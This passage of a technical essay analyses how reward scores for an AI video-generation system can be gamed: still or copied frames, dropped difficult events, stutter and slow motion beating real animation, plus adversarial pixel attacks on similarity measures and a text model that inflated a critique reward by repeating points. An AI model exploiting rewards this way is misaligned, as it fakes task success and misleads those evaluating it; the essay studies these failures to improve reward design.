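The good results on NIGHTS are for ordinary images. Croce and colleagues also altered the reference images to mislead the measure, changing pixel brightness by at most 4 steps on the usual 255-step scale. The pictures would have looked essentially unchanged to a person. DINO's agreement with people fell from 90.2% to 1.1%, and agreement fell to zero for every standard CLIP model they tested. Scores could fall below 50% because the alterations were designed to reverse the measure's answer.

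LPIPS has the same weakness. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) found nearly invisible changes that pushed almost all of their test images past an LPIPS distance of 0.5, a level at which earlier researchers expected people to see a difference. They then retrained the measure on images altered in this way so that it would match human judgments despite the changes. On one group of image pairs, agreement with people rose from 70.0% to 75.2% when the images were altered and slipped from 83.5% to 83.0% when they were not. This modest improvement did not hold up well elsewhere. When Croce and colleagues tested the retrained measure on NIGHTS, it agreed with people 71.6% of the time on normal images and 16.2% on altered ones.

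Later variants have done better. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built *LipSim*, a measure mathematically guaranteed to be robust to all changes below a certain size. Croce and colleagues instead made the CLIP network robust, and their best version without training on similarity judgements scored 92.3% on normal images and 81.9% on altered ones. They also started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels to maximise its similarity to a photograph. This produced noise that standard CLIP scored as similar, but a recognisable reconstruction when they used a robust CLIP.

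A prompt writer cannot adjust pixels like this, so it has fewer ways to exploit the measure than these attacks suggest. But making a measure robust to tiny changes does not protect it against large ones. It can still score an image with a sixth finger too highly, because it gives little weight to the extra finger even though the change is visible.

### When similarity is the right objective

Many tasks have one correct answer. If someone asks for code that reproduces a given chart, the target is fully visible and a perfect copy exists, which is both as close and as realistic as possible. Blau and Michaeli's conflict between closeness and realism does not arise, so it makes sense to reward similarity. The choice of measure still matters, because a feature distance can be zero for a picture with errors if the network gives it the same features as the target. An exact pixel comparison avoids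 this problem, since it reaches zero only for an identical picture.

Closeness to the original can also deserve priority over realism when a perfect copy is impossible. Blau and Michaeli mention that medical imaging may need low distortion. A scan that is blurred where the data are uncertain is more useful to a doctor than a sharp one with an invented tumour. In the insect example, the half-transparent legs show that the leg's position is uncertain, while a realistic image with the leg in a randomly chosen position hides that uncertainty.

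## What goes wrong when one reference and one frame decide the score?

Comparing every frame of a 100-frame trilobite video with each of the 9,088 reference photographs gives 908,800 distances. The realism score uses only one of them, the distance from the worst frame to its closest photograph. Choosing the score this way would cause problems even if the distance measure agreed perfectly with human judgement.

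### The directed Hausdorff distance

Write $F$ for the set of frames and $X$ for the reference set. The quantity

$$h(F, X) = \max_{f \in F}\ \min_{x \in X} D(f, x)$$

is the directed Hausdorff distance from $F$ to $X$, a standard way to compare two sets of points, named after the mathematician Felix Hausdorff. The trilobite realism score is $-h(F, X)$. A video scores at least $-r$ exactly when every frame lies within a distance $r$ of at least one photograph.

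The distance is directed, so swapping the two sets can change it. Suppose each picture is a point on a line, with photographs at 0, 10 and 100 and frames at 1 and 2. The frame at 2 is furthest from its nearest photograph, which is at 0, so $h(F, X) = 2$. In the other direction, the photograph at 100 is 98 away from its nearest frame, so $h(X, F) = 98$. The realism score uses only $h(F, X)$, so it stays the same whether the video resembles one photograph or thousands.

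A single photograph can therefore be the match for every frame. If all 100 frames copy the same fossil picture, and identical pictures have a distance of zero, the video gets the maximum score of zero. The score doesn't drop if the other 9,087 photographs show poses and angles that the video never includes.

Adding photographs to the reference set can never lower a score. Each frame's closest match in the larger set is at least as close as before, so the largest of these distances cannot grow. *MyStyle* (2022), a paper on generating pictures of a particular person, notes that its own measure, the maximum similarity to a set of photographs, also rises as the set grows. Scores from reference sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and a better score after enlarging the set is no evidence of better videos.

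This property is harmless, even desirable, when the new photographs are good. If someone adds the first picture of a trilobite seen from the side, side views should score better. But a bad photograph also raises the scores of frames that resemble it. Suppose someone files a photograph of bare rock among the fossils by mistake. A good frame at a distance of 30 from its closest fossil keeps its score of −30. A frame of bare rock, previously 80 from its closest photograph, might now be at a distance of 5 and easily beat the good frame. A badly blurred photograph would do the same for blurred frames. Because only the closest photograph counts, the thousands of good ones can't offset the bad one as they would in an average.

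Large collections make such a loophole likely. If each photograph independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, a collection of 9,088 contains about nine faulty ones on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 9,000. Training can find the loophole only if some prompt makes the generator draw something similar to a faulty photograph.

A few reference pictures, or their defects, can have a large effect on a generator's output, as an experiment without any reward shows. In *Follow the Mean*, Curvo, Zhdanov and colleagues (2026) steered an image generator with a small bank of example pictures. At each step of generation, their method pulls the unfinished picture towards an average of the examples, weighted towards those closest to it. Asked for an animal in a savanna, the unsteered generator drew no zebras in 50 attempts. With 20 zebra pictures in the bank, it drew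 zebras in all 50. With two zebras among 18 other pictures, it drew 12 (24%), although zebras made up only 10% of the bank. When Curvo and colleagues shrank, blurred and compressed the 20 zebra pictures, the generator drew 31 zebras, and the outputs were much less varied than with the clean bank (an average LPIPS distance of 0.241 instead of 0.426). They attribute this to the low-variance look of the degraded pictures, which carried over along with the subject. Because the method averages the references instead of using only the closest one, the experiment doesn't test the loophole.

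### How much of the score is luck?

Any automatic distance between two images depends partly on chance. A crack in the rock may happen to line up with an edge in the frame and make the distance smaller. Taking the smallest of many distances selects for such chance matches, and taking the largest selects for chance mismatches.

Suppose a frame's distance to each photograph is the same average plus an independent, normally distributed random error. The smallest distance then lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean with 100 photographs, and about 3.8 below with 9,088. The closest photograph therefore looks like a very good match, although it is closest only by chance.

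Real distances are correlated, since a frame that looks like one *Eoredlichia* tends to look like the others. If three quarters of the variance in the errors is common to all the photographs, only the remaining quarter can produce lucky matches, and the gap falls from 3.8 to 1.9 standard deviations. Luck also improves every frame's score by roughly the same amount, whichever script produced it, so it does not by itself favour one script over another.

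The worst-frame rule favours scripts that produce motionless videos over scripts that produce moving ones, even when the videos are equally realistic on average. If each distinct frame's distance to its closest photograph varies around the same average with an independent normal error, the worst of 100 different frames in a moving video has an expected distance about 2.5 standard deviations above that average. A motionless video repeats one frame 100 times, so it has only one error, which is zero on average, and it avoids this penalty.

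(The standard deviation here measures variation between frames, so one cannot simply subtract the 2.5 from the 3.8 above. If the only variation came from independent errors in all 908,800 comparisons, a typical frame's closest match would lie 3.8 standard deviations below the mean and the worst frame's about 3.3 below. The penalty for motion would then be about half of one standard deviation of the original errors.)

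The chance of winning doesn't depend on the errors following a bell curve. The two videos have 101 errors between them, 100 for the moving video and one for the still. If these are independent and have the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest. The still loses only if its error is the largest, which has a 1 in 101 chance. This matters for the trilobite system because KTO favours the output that wins more often.

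Neighbouring frames of a real video resemble each other, so 100 frames might vary only as much as ten independent ones. The worst of ten would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the still would win ten times out of eleven. Shorter clips also get an advantage, though a smaller one, since the worst of 25 independent frames is about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The realism score alone creates these advantages, and the smoothness score adds a further reward for stillness.

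### Worst frame, best frame and average frame

Taking the maximum over frames selects the worst frame if the score is a distance, but the best frame if it is a similarity. If a programmer replaces a distance with a count of matching keypoints and forgets to change the maximum to a minimum, the score will depend on the best frame instead of the worst.

The following invented distances show how much depends on this choice. Lower is better.

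| Video | Distances of the four frames | Worst frame | Best frame | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural motion | 30, 35, 40, 55 | 55 | 30 | **40** |
| Still | 45, 45, 45, 45 | **45** | 45 | 45 |
| One perfect frame among bad ones | 0, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | **0** | 60 |

Each rule has a different winner. Under the worst-frame rule, the still scores higher than natural motion, even though three of the four moving frames are closer to a photograph than the still is. The best-frame rule gives a more absurd result, because a video can earn a perfect score by copying a fossil in one frame and showing anything in the rest.

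The natural video wins under the mean here only because the still is a mediocre picture. If the still instead repeated the natural video's first frame, with a distance of 30 throughout, it would win under the worst-frame rule and the mean, and tie under the best-frame rule. In any video, replacing every frame with a copy of the best one cannot increase any of the distances, so it cannot hurt a score that depends only on those distances and never worsens when they fall. Averaging therefore removes the special penalty for variation but does not reward motion.

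### Leaving out the hard moments

A prompt writer can also avoid the worst-frame penalty by choosing easier events. Suppose a trilobite crawls forwards at a distance of 30 from its nearest photographs, turns around at 60, and goes partly behind a sponge at 70. The video scores −70. Drawing the turn better, at 50, would not change the score, because the frames with the sponge would still be the worst. Removing the sponge would raise the score to −60, and removing the turn as well would raise it to −30. The honest way to reach −30 would be to draw both events well enough to match the fossil photographs as closely as the crawl does. This may be impossible, because a half-hidden animal looks different from a fully visible fossil.

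A prompt writer is well placed to make such cuts. The optimised sand script, which no longer hides the trilobite, may be an example.

Choosing an easy shot is sometimes acceptable. Human film-makers avoid effects they can't do well, and a user who asks only for a crawling trilobite has no reason to complain if it never turns. Avoiding the turn becomes reward hacking when the user asked for one, or when turning disappears from every video the system makes. The realism score depends only on the frames, not on the request, so it can't detect either case.

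There is some evidence that which frames are scored affects how much a video moves. In *Reward-Forcing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a video generator to produce a clip one stretch after another. They first trained it on about 1,400 examples of how the original model turns noise into video, from which it learned consistent motion but little texture. Then they trained it to raise its score on ImageReward, a model of people's preferences between images, and compared rewarding only the last frame with rewarding randomly selected frames.

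With random frames, the amount of motion was more than 10 percentage points lower. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to ImageReward, which judges single pictures and has no information about movement, so rewarding frames throughout the clip favours static visual features. Scoring only the last frame preserved motion better and still raised the total score on VBench, a collection of 16 tests for generated video, from 68.77 before the reward training to 84.92 after.

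This result applies only partly to the trilobite system. Zhang and colleagues changed the generator, and their reward measured human preference rather than closeness to reference photographs. They also didn't test a worst-frame rule. Under that rule, as under random selection, any frame may be the one that counts, so a similar loss of motion would not be surprising. Rewarding only the last frame would work badly for a prompt writer. Early mistakes tend to spoil the ending in a generator that builds each stretch of video on the one before, but a prompt writer could end every script with the animal resting in full view.

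### Copying the reference

The clearest measurements of what happens when a system stays too close to its references come from face generation. In *WithAnyone*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied generators that make a new picture of a person from a reference photograph and a text prompt. Developers had mostly measured success by how similar the new face was to the reference photograph. A generator can maximise this score by pasting in the reference face, even if the prompt asks for a smile or a turned head.

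To measure the problem, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 435 cases. Each has a real target photograph, a prompt that describes it, and a different photograph of each person in it to serve as the reference. They compared faces by the features of a face-recognition network, using the cosine of the angle between two lists of features, which is 1 for identical faces. Let $\theta_{gt}$ be the angle between the generated face and the target, $\theta_{gr}$ the angle between the generated face and the reference, and $\theta_{tr}$ the angle between the target and the reference. Their copy-paste score is

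$$M = \frac{\theta_{gt} - \theta_{gr}}{\theta_{tr}},$$

with a small constant to prevent division by zero. It is 1 for a face identical to the reference and −1 for one identical to the target. These are some of the average results for pictures of one person:

| Picture | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID (an earlier generator) | 0.734 | 0.464 | 0.337 |
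| WithAnyone | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |
| The real target photograph | 0.521 | 1.000 | −0.999 |
| The reference photograph itself | 1.000 | 0.521 | 0.999 |

The real target has a similarity of only 0.521 to the reference, because the same person looks different with another expression or in different lighting. Eleven of the fifteen generators in the comparison scored higher, so a ranking by reference similarity would place a genuine photograph of the right person below eleven generated ones.

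Similarity to the target, which Xu and colleagues prefer as their main measure, does not expose copying on its own. A pasted reference face would score 0.521, while no generator scored above 0.464. The two generators in the table resemble the target about equally, but one has more than twice the copy-paste score of the other. When ten participants ranked 230 groups of images, their judgements of copying had a moderate positive correlation with the copy-paste score.

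Xu and colleagues attribute the copying largely to training in which the reference and the desired output are the same photograph. They compared versions of their model trained with and without a phase in which half the examples used two different photographs of the same person. Adding this phase lowered similarity to the reference from 0.625 to 0.551, while similarity to the target barely changed, from 0.406 to 0.405. Reward hacking would also raise similarity to the reference with almost no gain in similarity to the target, although here the shortcut came from training the model to reconstruct photographs, not from a reward.

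Yuan (2026), in *AnyPhoto*, found the same shortcut while building a generator for group pictures. One intermediate version had a reference similarity of 0.836 and a copy-paste score of 0.518, and its faces still looked like pasted photographs when the prompt asked for line art. Yuan then swapped some of the reference faces for other photographs of the same people during training, and blurred or recoloured the faces given to the model as conditions. This cut the copy-paste score to 0.071, but similarity to the target also fell, from 0.494 to 0.215. Adding a direct training objective for facial similarity raised target similarity to 0.424 and the copy-paste score to 0.186. Closeness to a reference evidently mixes real likeness with copying, and a single similarity score does not separate the two.

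Another test of likeness checks whether a generated picture retrieves the right individual from a collection. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) proposes such a test, but reports that systems that reproduce large parts of the reference image can score almost perfectly, so it recommends against using the test alone.

All of these generators receive the reference picture as an input and can copy its details directly into their output. A prompt writer can cause copying only if the generator has memorised a photograph, as the fine-tuned trilobite generator might have.

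### The reward and the copy check are the same quantity

Follow the Mean includes a test that one could apply to such videos. Because its method pulls pictures towards reference images, Curvo and colleagues had to check that it was not just reproducing them. They used SSCD, a neural network trained to detect copied images, and computed for each output $f$

$$c(f) = \max_{x \in X} s(f, x),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the SSCD features of two images and $X$ is the bank of 20 references. They reported the average of $c$ and the share of outputs above 0.85.

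The average was 0.525 with steering, compared with 0.331 to 0.357 for the unsteered generator and four other methods that never used the bank. None of the 2,212 steered pictures exceeded 0.85, and Curvo and colleagues found no direct copying when they looked at the closest pairs. They warn that they tested only one detector, with one threshold and one steering strength, and that outputs come much closer to individual references if the steering stays strong late in the process.

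Now suppose that someone turns the SSCD similarity into a distance, $D = 1 - s$, and uses it in the realism score. The distance from a frame to its closest reference is then $1 - c(f)$, so the score becomes

$$R = \min_t c(f_t) - 1.$$

The closest-reference score rewards the same close similarity to a reference that the copy check flags. A video scores above −0.15 only if every frame exceeds the 0.85 threshold. With enough optimisation and a generator able to reproduce its references, training would end with a video in which every frame is a suspected copy.

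ORB would give different numbers, because it compares local patches and was not designed to find copies. Two photographs of different fossils may share many patches without either being a copy. But an exact copy gets the best possible result under both measures, and training pushes the model towards that result.

A moderate value of $c$ is harder to interpret. The steering was meant to produce the rise from about 0.34 to 0.525, and a prompt writer that learned to request accurate anatomy would also produce frames closer to the fossils. For comparison, one could set aside a few hundred fossil photographs, keeping all pictures of the same specimen on one side of the split, and measure the distance from each one to its nearest neighbour among the rest. If generated frames are closer to the references than nearly all the held-out photographs are, the extra closeness is more likely to come from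 copying than from realism.

### Other ways of combining the distances

This suggests replacing $D$ in the realism score with $\max(D, d_0)$, where $d_0$ is the typical distance between a held-out photograph and its nearest reference. A frame's score then stops improving once it is as close to a reference as a new real photograph would be. This removes the incentive to turn a good frame into a copy, but a copied frame still gets the full score, and so does a copy of the bare rock.

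Averaging the distances over frames prevents one frame from setting the score. It also removes the penalty of 2.5 standard deviations for variety, because the mean of many errors that are each zero on average has an expected value of zero. However, if 99 frames are at a distance of 30 and the animal falls apart in the last one, at 300, the mean is only 32.7, so averaging can hide the kind of failure that the worst-frame rule is meant to catch.

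The *partial* Hausdorff distance is a compromise that replaces the maximum with a lower-ranked value, or quantile. If the score takes the tenth-largest of 100 frame distances, a brief glitch cannot decide it, and under the same normal idealisation the penalty for variety drops from about 2.5 to about 1.3 standard deviations. But the nine worst frames then have no effect on the score. At 25 frames per second they last more than a third of a second, and a viewer would notice an animal whose body broke apart for that long. Turning around might take 30 frames, so a difficult turn would still determine the score, and a prompt writer would still gain by leaving it out.

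Averaging over all 9,088 reference photographs would stop a frame from scoring well by matching a single bad picture but, with squared pixel error, would reward blur, as in the insect example. Averaging over a frame's few closest references is better. If the score uses the five closest, a frame that matches the photograph of bare rock exactly but is 60 away from its next four references has an average distance of 48, so it loses to a genuine frame that is 30 away from each of five fossils. This method fails if the collection includes five near-identical pictures of the same rock, and it penalises a correct pose that only one photograph shows. It also does little about lucky matches, because under the earlier assumptions even the fifth-smallest of 9,088 distances lies about 3.3 standard deviations below the mean.

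None of these changes requires a video to resemble more than a handful of references. The *two-sided* Hausdorff distance does, because it takes the larger of the two directed distances:

$$H(F, X) = \max\{h(F, X),\ h(X, F)\}.$$

Every photograph now needs a frame nearby, so a still can no longer score well by matching a single fossil. But a single animation of a trilobite crossing the sea floor shouldn't have to reproduce 9,088 photographs, and a faulty photograph does even more harm than before. If the photograph of bare rock is 90 away from every frame and no other distance is as large, the score is −90, and the only way to improve it is to add a frame that looks like bare rock.

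The second direction makes more sense for a batch of videos, which together should show the animal in many poses. A partial version could ignore the few photographs the batch represents worst. But a batch of still videos, each copying a different photograph, would get a perfect score, so even this rule does not require motion in any single video.

*Density* and *coverage* compare sets of real and generated images by counting matches, ignoring exact distances. A generated frame matches a reference if it falls within that reference's neighbourhood, which extends to the fifth-nearest other reference. Density is the average number of references that each generated frame matches, divided by five. Coverage is the share of references matched by at least one generated frame.

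Both measures limit the influence of a bad photograph. A frame that lies only in the neighbourhood of the bare rock contributes 0.2 to density, while a frame among many similar fossils may lie in a dozen neighbourhoods and contribute 2.4. In coverage, the rock accounts for one part in 9,088. Once a frame is inside a reference's neighbourhood, moving closer to that reference doesn't raise either score unless the frame enters other neighbourhoods, which reduces the incentive to copy it exactly. However, a frame just outside every neighbourhood scores the same as pure noise, so there is little training signal at the start.

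Density and coverage also have opposite weaknesses. Density is highest where photographs are most crowded, so a prompt writer scores best by repeating the most commonly photographed view, ideally as a still image. Coverage rewards variety, but a video that showed a different fossil in each frame would score far better than a continuous walk. Like the two-sided distance, coverage suits a batch of videos better than a single one, but training would then need a way to work out how much each script contributed to the batch's score.

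Experience with text suggests that a model can still exploit a score that penalises both omissions and irrelevant additions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques similar to those of human reviewers. The first reward was recall, the share of the human points that the model's critique covered. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The researchers then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's points that match a human one) and so penalises irrelevant points. This worked for a while, but late in a longer training run the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the similarity reward rose as the reward for correct final judgements fell. The researchers then changed the similarity judge's instructions so that it first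 checks for repeated arguments.

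## Why do smoothness scores reward still video, and can that be corrected?

A motionless video already has an advantage under the worst-frame rule. The smoothness score gives it another, because it subtracts points for every change between neighbouring frames, whether the change is flicker or real movement.

### Two ways to lower the penalty

Let $d_t$ be the feature distance between frame $t$ and the next frame, and $n$ the number of such steps. The smoothness score is minus the sum of the squared steps, and this sum has two parts:

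$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t^2 = n\,\bar d^{\,2} + n\operatorname{Var}(d),$$

where $\bar d$ is the average step and $\operatorname{Var}(d)$ the variance of the steps. The variance is large when the picture barely changes for a while and then jumps, which is the fault that Wu and colleagues wanted to remove. The average is large when a lot changes from one frame to the next. Constant flicker would have this effect, but so would an animal walking.

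Suppose a clip has steps of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Its penalty, the sum of the squared steps, is 28, of which 16 comes from the average and 12 from the variance. Spreading the same total change over four steps of 2 removes the variance part. After that, a prompt writer can lower the penalty only by reducing the total change. For example, halving every step cuts the penalty from 16 to 4.

This score penalises walking heavily. A trilobite's legs return to the same position with every stride, so the features move away and come back, and the score counts the distance in both directions. Among clips that start and end in the same pose, one where the legs never move gets the smallest penalty.

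The score also depends on how the video is divided. Wu and colleagues mention that it can be calculated separately for each clip, the stretch between one instruction and the next. Because the score is a sum, not an average, short clips lose fewer points than long ones. Training added closely spaced instructions to the scene among the plants, so its separate clips would score higher even if the video stayed the same. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they scored that scene as a whole or clip by clip.

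### A photograph gets the highest possible score

The total reward in the trilobite system is the smoothness score plus the realism score, and neither can be above zero. A video that repeats one reference photograph gets the maximum realism score, if two identical pictures have an ORB distance of zero. It also gets the maximum smoothness score because nothing changes between its frames, so no video can have a higher total.

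Any moving video can be turned into a still one with a higher total score, even without a copied photograph. Repeating the frame with the best realism score throughout cannot lower the video's realism score, and it raises the smoothness score to zero. A cleaner fossil collection or a better distance measure would not change this, because the result depends only on how the formulas combine the distances.

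Stillness may raise the total score more than realism does because of the relative size of the two scores. Wu and colleagues define a frame's match score as one divided by its distance from the closest photograph, so the rise from 0.07 to 0.35 in the volcano scene means the distance fell from about 14 to about 3. If that frame were the worst in its video, perfecting it would add only 3 more points. The smoothness penalty, however, adds up about 100 steps. If the average squared step were 0.5 (an invented figure), the penalty would be about 50, and halving all the steps would gain about 37 points. Wu and colleagues add the scores without weights, so the balance between them depends on the units of each.

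Several things make it hard for a real prompt writer to reach this optimum. It can only write words, and the format calls for a description of the expected movement in each clip. It could write that the trilobite rests motionless, but a generator built for animation may add movement anyway. The generator also makes a separate clip for each instruction and joins them, so a frozen film would require several clips that all show the same picture. KTO learns only from scripts the model has written, and possibly none of these produces a perfect still. Wu and colleagues also describe repeating the training until the video is satisfactory, which a frozen film presumably would not be.

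Despite these obstacles, a prompt writer can still move partway towards still video by describing calmer events. In the sand scene, the original script has the sand settle "unevenly", while the optimised one has the water clear "serenely". In the published graph of neighbour distances, the line was generally lower between the peaks too after training, which could mean less flicker or less movement. Wu and colleagues did not measure the amount of motion, so we can't tell which from the graph.

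### The motion ladder

Removing motion from a video while leaving everything else unchanged can show whether scores prefer less motion. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used this test for models that edit existing footage. When asked to change a walking person's jacket, such a model should keep the person walking.

For each edited video, they made three versions with less motion. "Hold-2" keeps every second frame and shows it twice. "Hold-4" keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times. The frozen version repeats the first frame. All have the same length as the original, and together the four clips form what Li and colleagues call a motion ladder. They built ladders for 120 videos from VE-Bench, a collection of edits by eight models with human quality ratings. The average scores were:

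| Score | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO similarity of neighbouring frames (higher is better) | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| Warping error (lower is better) | 33.20 | 23.39 | 16.08 | 0.03 |
| VideoReward, motion quality (higher is better) | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| VideoReward, match with text (higher is better) | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 |

The frozen clips were bound to get the highest DINO score, since identical frames have the highest possible similarity. The two middle columns are more informative because they show that the score rises even when only some of the motion disappears. Warping error, which uses estimates of how each part of the picture moves between frames, also improves as motion decreases.

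More surprisingly, the motion-quality score from VideoReward, a model trained on human judgements of video, was highest on average for clips with no motion. In 98% of cases, at least one of the three altered versions scored higher than the original.

Li and colleagues also tested a composite score of the kind used to train editing models, which combines agreement with the instruction, similarity to the source video, and consistency over time. An altered version scored highest in 97% of cases, which fell to 62% when consistency over time was left out. On edits by another model, UniVideo, leaving it out lowered the rate from 100% to 83%.

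Three of the four clips on each ladder are altered, so a scorer that chose at random would pick an altered one 75% of the time. The 97% is clear evidence of a preference for less motion, while 62% is slightly better than chance, since a lower figure means fewer altered clips were picked. VideoReward's overall score picked an altered clip in 76% of cases, and a similar model, VideoScore, did so in 80%. Those results suggest an inability to tell the clips apart more than a preference for stillness.

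In an online study, Li and colleagues showed 25 raters an original edit next to an altered version and asked which one "better executes the instruction". Excluding votes for "about the same", the raters chose the original over hold-2 in 96% of votes and over hold-4 in 98%. The composite agreed with the majority of raters in only 23% of the hold-2 comparisons and 13% of the hold-4 comparisons, which is worse than choosing at random.

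### Stutter and slow motion

It may seem odd that a consistency score prefers hold-2, which makes a video visibly jerky. The published averages allow a rough explanation.

If the DINO score is the average cosine similarity of neighbouring frames, as is usual, subtracting it from one gives their average distance, which is 0.131 for the originals and 0.081 for hold-2. In a hold-2 clip, half of the neighbouring pairs are the same frame shown twice, so their distance is zero. The other half are two frames apart in the original, so their distances must average about 2 × 0.081 = 0.162. This is only about 1.24 times the average distance between neighbouring frames in the originals. The same calculation for hold-4 gives a ratio of about 1.5 for frames that are four apart. Both ratios are inferred from the averages, since Li and colleagues do not report them.

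Holding each frame for twice as long halves the number of changes, but each change is then a two-frame jump. This raises the smoothness score whenever the penalty for a two-frame jump is less than twice the penalty for an ordinary step. Here it is 1.24 times, so the total penalty falls by about 38%.

The trilobite score squares the distances between Inception features, so whether stutter would raise it depends on how those features change between frames. If they move steadily in one direction, a two-frame jump is twice as long as a single step and incurs four times the penalty, so holding frames doubles the total. If they only flicker around a fixed value, a two-frame jump is on average no longer than a single step, so holding frames halves the total. One minus the cosine similarity also behaves like a squared distance, so the ratio of 1.24 suggests that most of the frame-to-frame change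 in these edits was flicker. A trilobite generator with as much flicker would probably get a better smoothness score if it stuttered.

Slow motion avoids the jumps. Li and colleagues also slowed the edits to a fifth of their speed and blended neighbouring frames to fill the gaps. DINO similarity was higher for the slowed clip in 97.5% of cases. Under the trilobite score, the penalty for steps one fifth as long would be about a twenty-fifth as large. Slow motion is probably the more realistic danger, because a prompt-writing model can easily ask a generator for a slow, gentle crawl but can hardly ask it to show each frame twice.

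### Does optimisation actually remove the motion?

A score that favours still clips causes harm only if training can lead the model to produce them. Li and colleagues tested this in several ways and got mixed results.

One experiment left UniVideo's weights unchanged and adjusted the random noise from which it generates a video. The first 40 steps matched the appearance of an existing edit. The next 80 limited the reward for appearance, so that the score could improve only through consistency over time. Measured motion fell by 55%, from 0.044 to 0.020. The CLIP score for agreement with the text rose from 0.61 to 0.72, so someone who checked only that score would have concluded that the videos were getting better.

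Li and colleagues also fine-tuned UniVideo on the composite reward. Motion fell by 28% overall, and by 61% among videos whose initial edits had real motion. They report that their own reward preserved motion better than the composite for every video in this second group, with a p-value of 0.016 on a one-sided sign test. A unanimous result gives that p-value when there are six videos, so the 61% figure seems to rest on very few videos.

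On another generator, CogVideoX-2b, the same composite reward increased motion by 19% over eight videos. A reward based on VideoScore's consistency rating reduced motion on that generator by 42%, and one based on estimated movement between frames reduced it by 88%. Motion did not fall noticeably when Li and colleagues used best-of-n selection on UniVideo's edits.

The CogVideoX result means that the ladder cannot predict the effect of training. The composite chose an altered clip in 97% of ladders, yet one of the two generators trained on it began producing videos with more motion. The ladder shows which direction a score favours, but a generator may gain points more easily in another way, such as by following the instruction more closely.

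A simpler explanation for the best-of-n result is that selection can choose only among the videos a generator produces, and none of UniVideo's ordinary outputs resembled a frozen clip. The trilobite system begins in a similar position, because it ranks scripts from the untrained prompt writer, so a single round of training might do little harm. But KTO makes the winning scripts more likely. If calmer scripts win, the next batch will contain more of them, and the calmest of those can win again. This effect can build up over repeated rounds of training, but not under best-of-n selection alone. None of these experiments trained a prompt writer, so how far the process would go is unknown.

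### Measuring motion separately

One response is to report smoothness and amount of motion separately. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) divides generated video quality into dimensions, including motion smoothness and dynamic degree, and collects human preferences for each. According to *Preserve, Reveal, Expand* (2026), the smoothness test uses a model that fills in missing frames to assess how predictable the movement is. A still video is perfectly predictable, so it should score well. Dynamic degree uses *optical flow*, an estimate of how far each pixel's content moves between two frames. *VideoJAM* (2025) uses the two scores together, on the grounds that a good video should contain motion and the motion should be coherent.

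Many other quality scores also favour still video. Li and colleagues cite DEVIL, a 2024 method for evaluating generated video, for the finding that videos with little motion get inflated quality scores. That would affect comparisons between generators even if nobody trained on the scores.

Still video can also result from training without a smoothness score. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator that became static when trained on HPSv3, a model of human preferences that rates frames one at a time. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder loss of motion with another image reward. Such rewards can favour still video because a moving subject is harder to draw well, even though, unlike the smoothness score, they do not directly penalise change. The LongCat developers report that adding a reward for motion quality counteracted the problem, but their evidence is a set of example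 videos, which does not show how much motion returned.

In a more recent experiment, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) compares three sets of rewards for training Wan2.1, a text-to-video generator. The first consists of VideoAlign's scores for agreement with the text, motion quality and visual quality. The second replaces the visual quality score with HPSv3. The third adds a bonus for motion.

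| Training rewards | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign with HPSv3 | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| VideoAlign with HPSv3 and motion bonus | 75.00 | 84.13 |

All four dynamic degree values are multiples of 1/72, so each is probably the percentage of 72 test videos that moved more than some threshold. If so, 39 videos passed before training and only two passed after training on VideoAlign.

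With the second set of rewards, only four videos passed, yet the overall score was more than four points higher than before training. Dynamic degree is one of 16 dimensions in that score, so improvements elsewhere outweighed the loss of nearly all motion. Measuring motion separately therefore helps only if someone checks the motion score as well as the overall one.

The first two sets of rewards both included a motion quality score, but it did not prevent the collapse. This may be because VideoAlign's motion score appears to be the one that Li and colleagues tested as VideoReward, which rose as clips froze. The LongCat developers also started from VideoAlign, but they fine-tuned it on their own annotated videos and converted the videos to greyscale so that it would not favour particular colours. The name "motion quality" is therefore weak evidence that a score will protect motion. A motion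 ladder would be a quick check before training.

### Adding a bonus for motion

The bonus in the last row of the table works as follows. The scorer takes eight pairs of neighbouring frames from each clip and estimates the optical flow for each pair. It finds the fastest-moving 5% of pixels and calculates their average speed $m_k$. The bonus is

$$R_{\mathrm{dt}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} \min\!\left(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\, 1\right),$$

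where $\tau$ is a speed threshold that depends on the size of the picture. Movement beyond the threshold earns nothing extra, so the generator has no reason to move things as fast as possible.

The threshold is high for a slow animal. At the resolution used for Wan2.1, it is 11.25 pixels per frame at 15 frames per second, which is fast enough to cross the whole picture in about five seconds. If a trilobite took ten seconds and nothing else in the scene moved faster, the video would earn only half the bonus, even if that were the right speed for the trilobite.

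A more serious weakness is that optical flow between two frames does not show whether an animal travels across the scene or only moves back and forth. An animal that repeatedly jumped 12 pixels to the left and then 12 pixels back would get the full bonus. The fastest 5% of pixels also need not belong to the animal. In a frame of 480 by 832 pixels, they cover an area equal to a square of about 141 by 141 pixels. Swirling sand could fill that area while the trilobite stood still, and so could a stream of bubbles, which a prompt writer could add in three words.

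In the trilobite system, this bonus would replace one false optimum with another, because a fossil photograph that slides back and forth across the screen could beat both a still photograph and a real animation. The sliding photograph has high optical flow, so it gets the bonus. ORB matches patches regardless of their position, so the realism score stays close to zero. The smoothness score also stays high if the Inception features are largely invariant to position.

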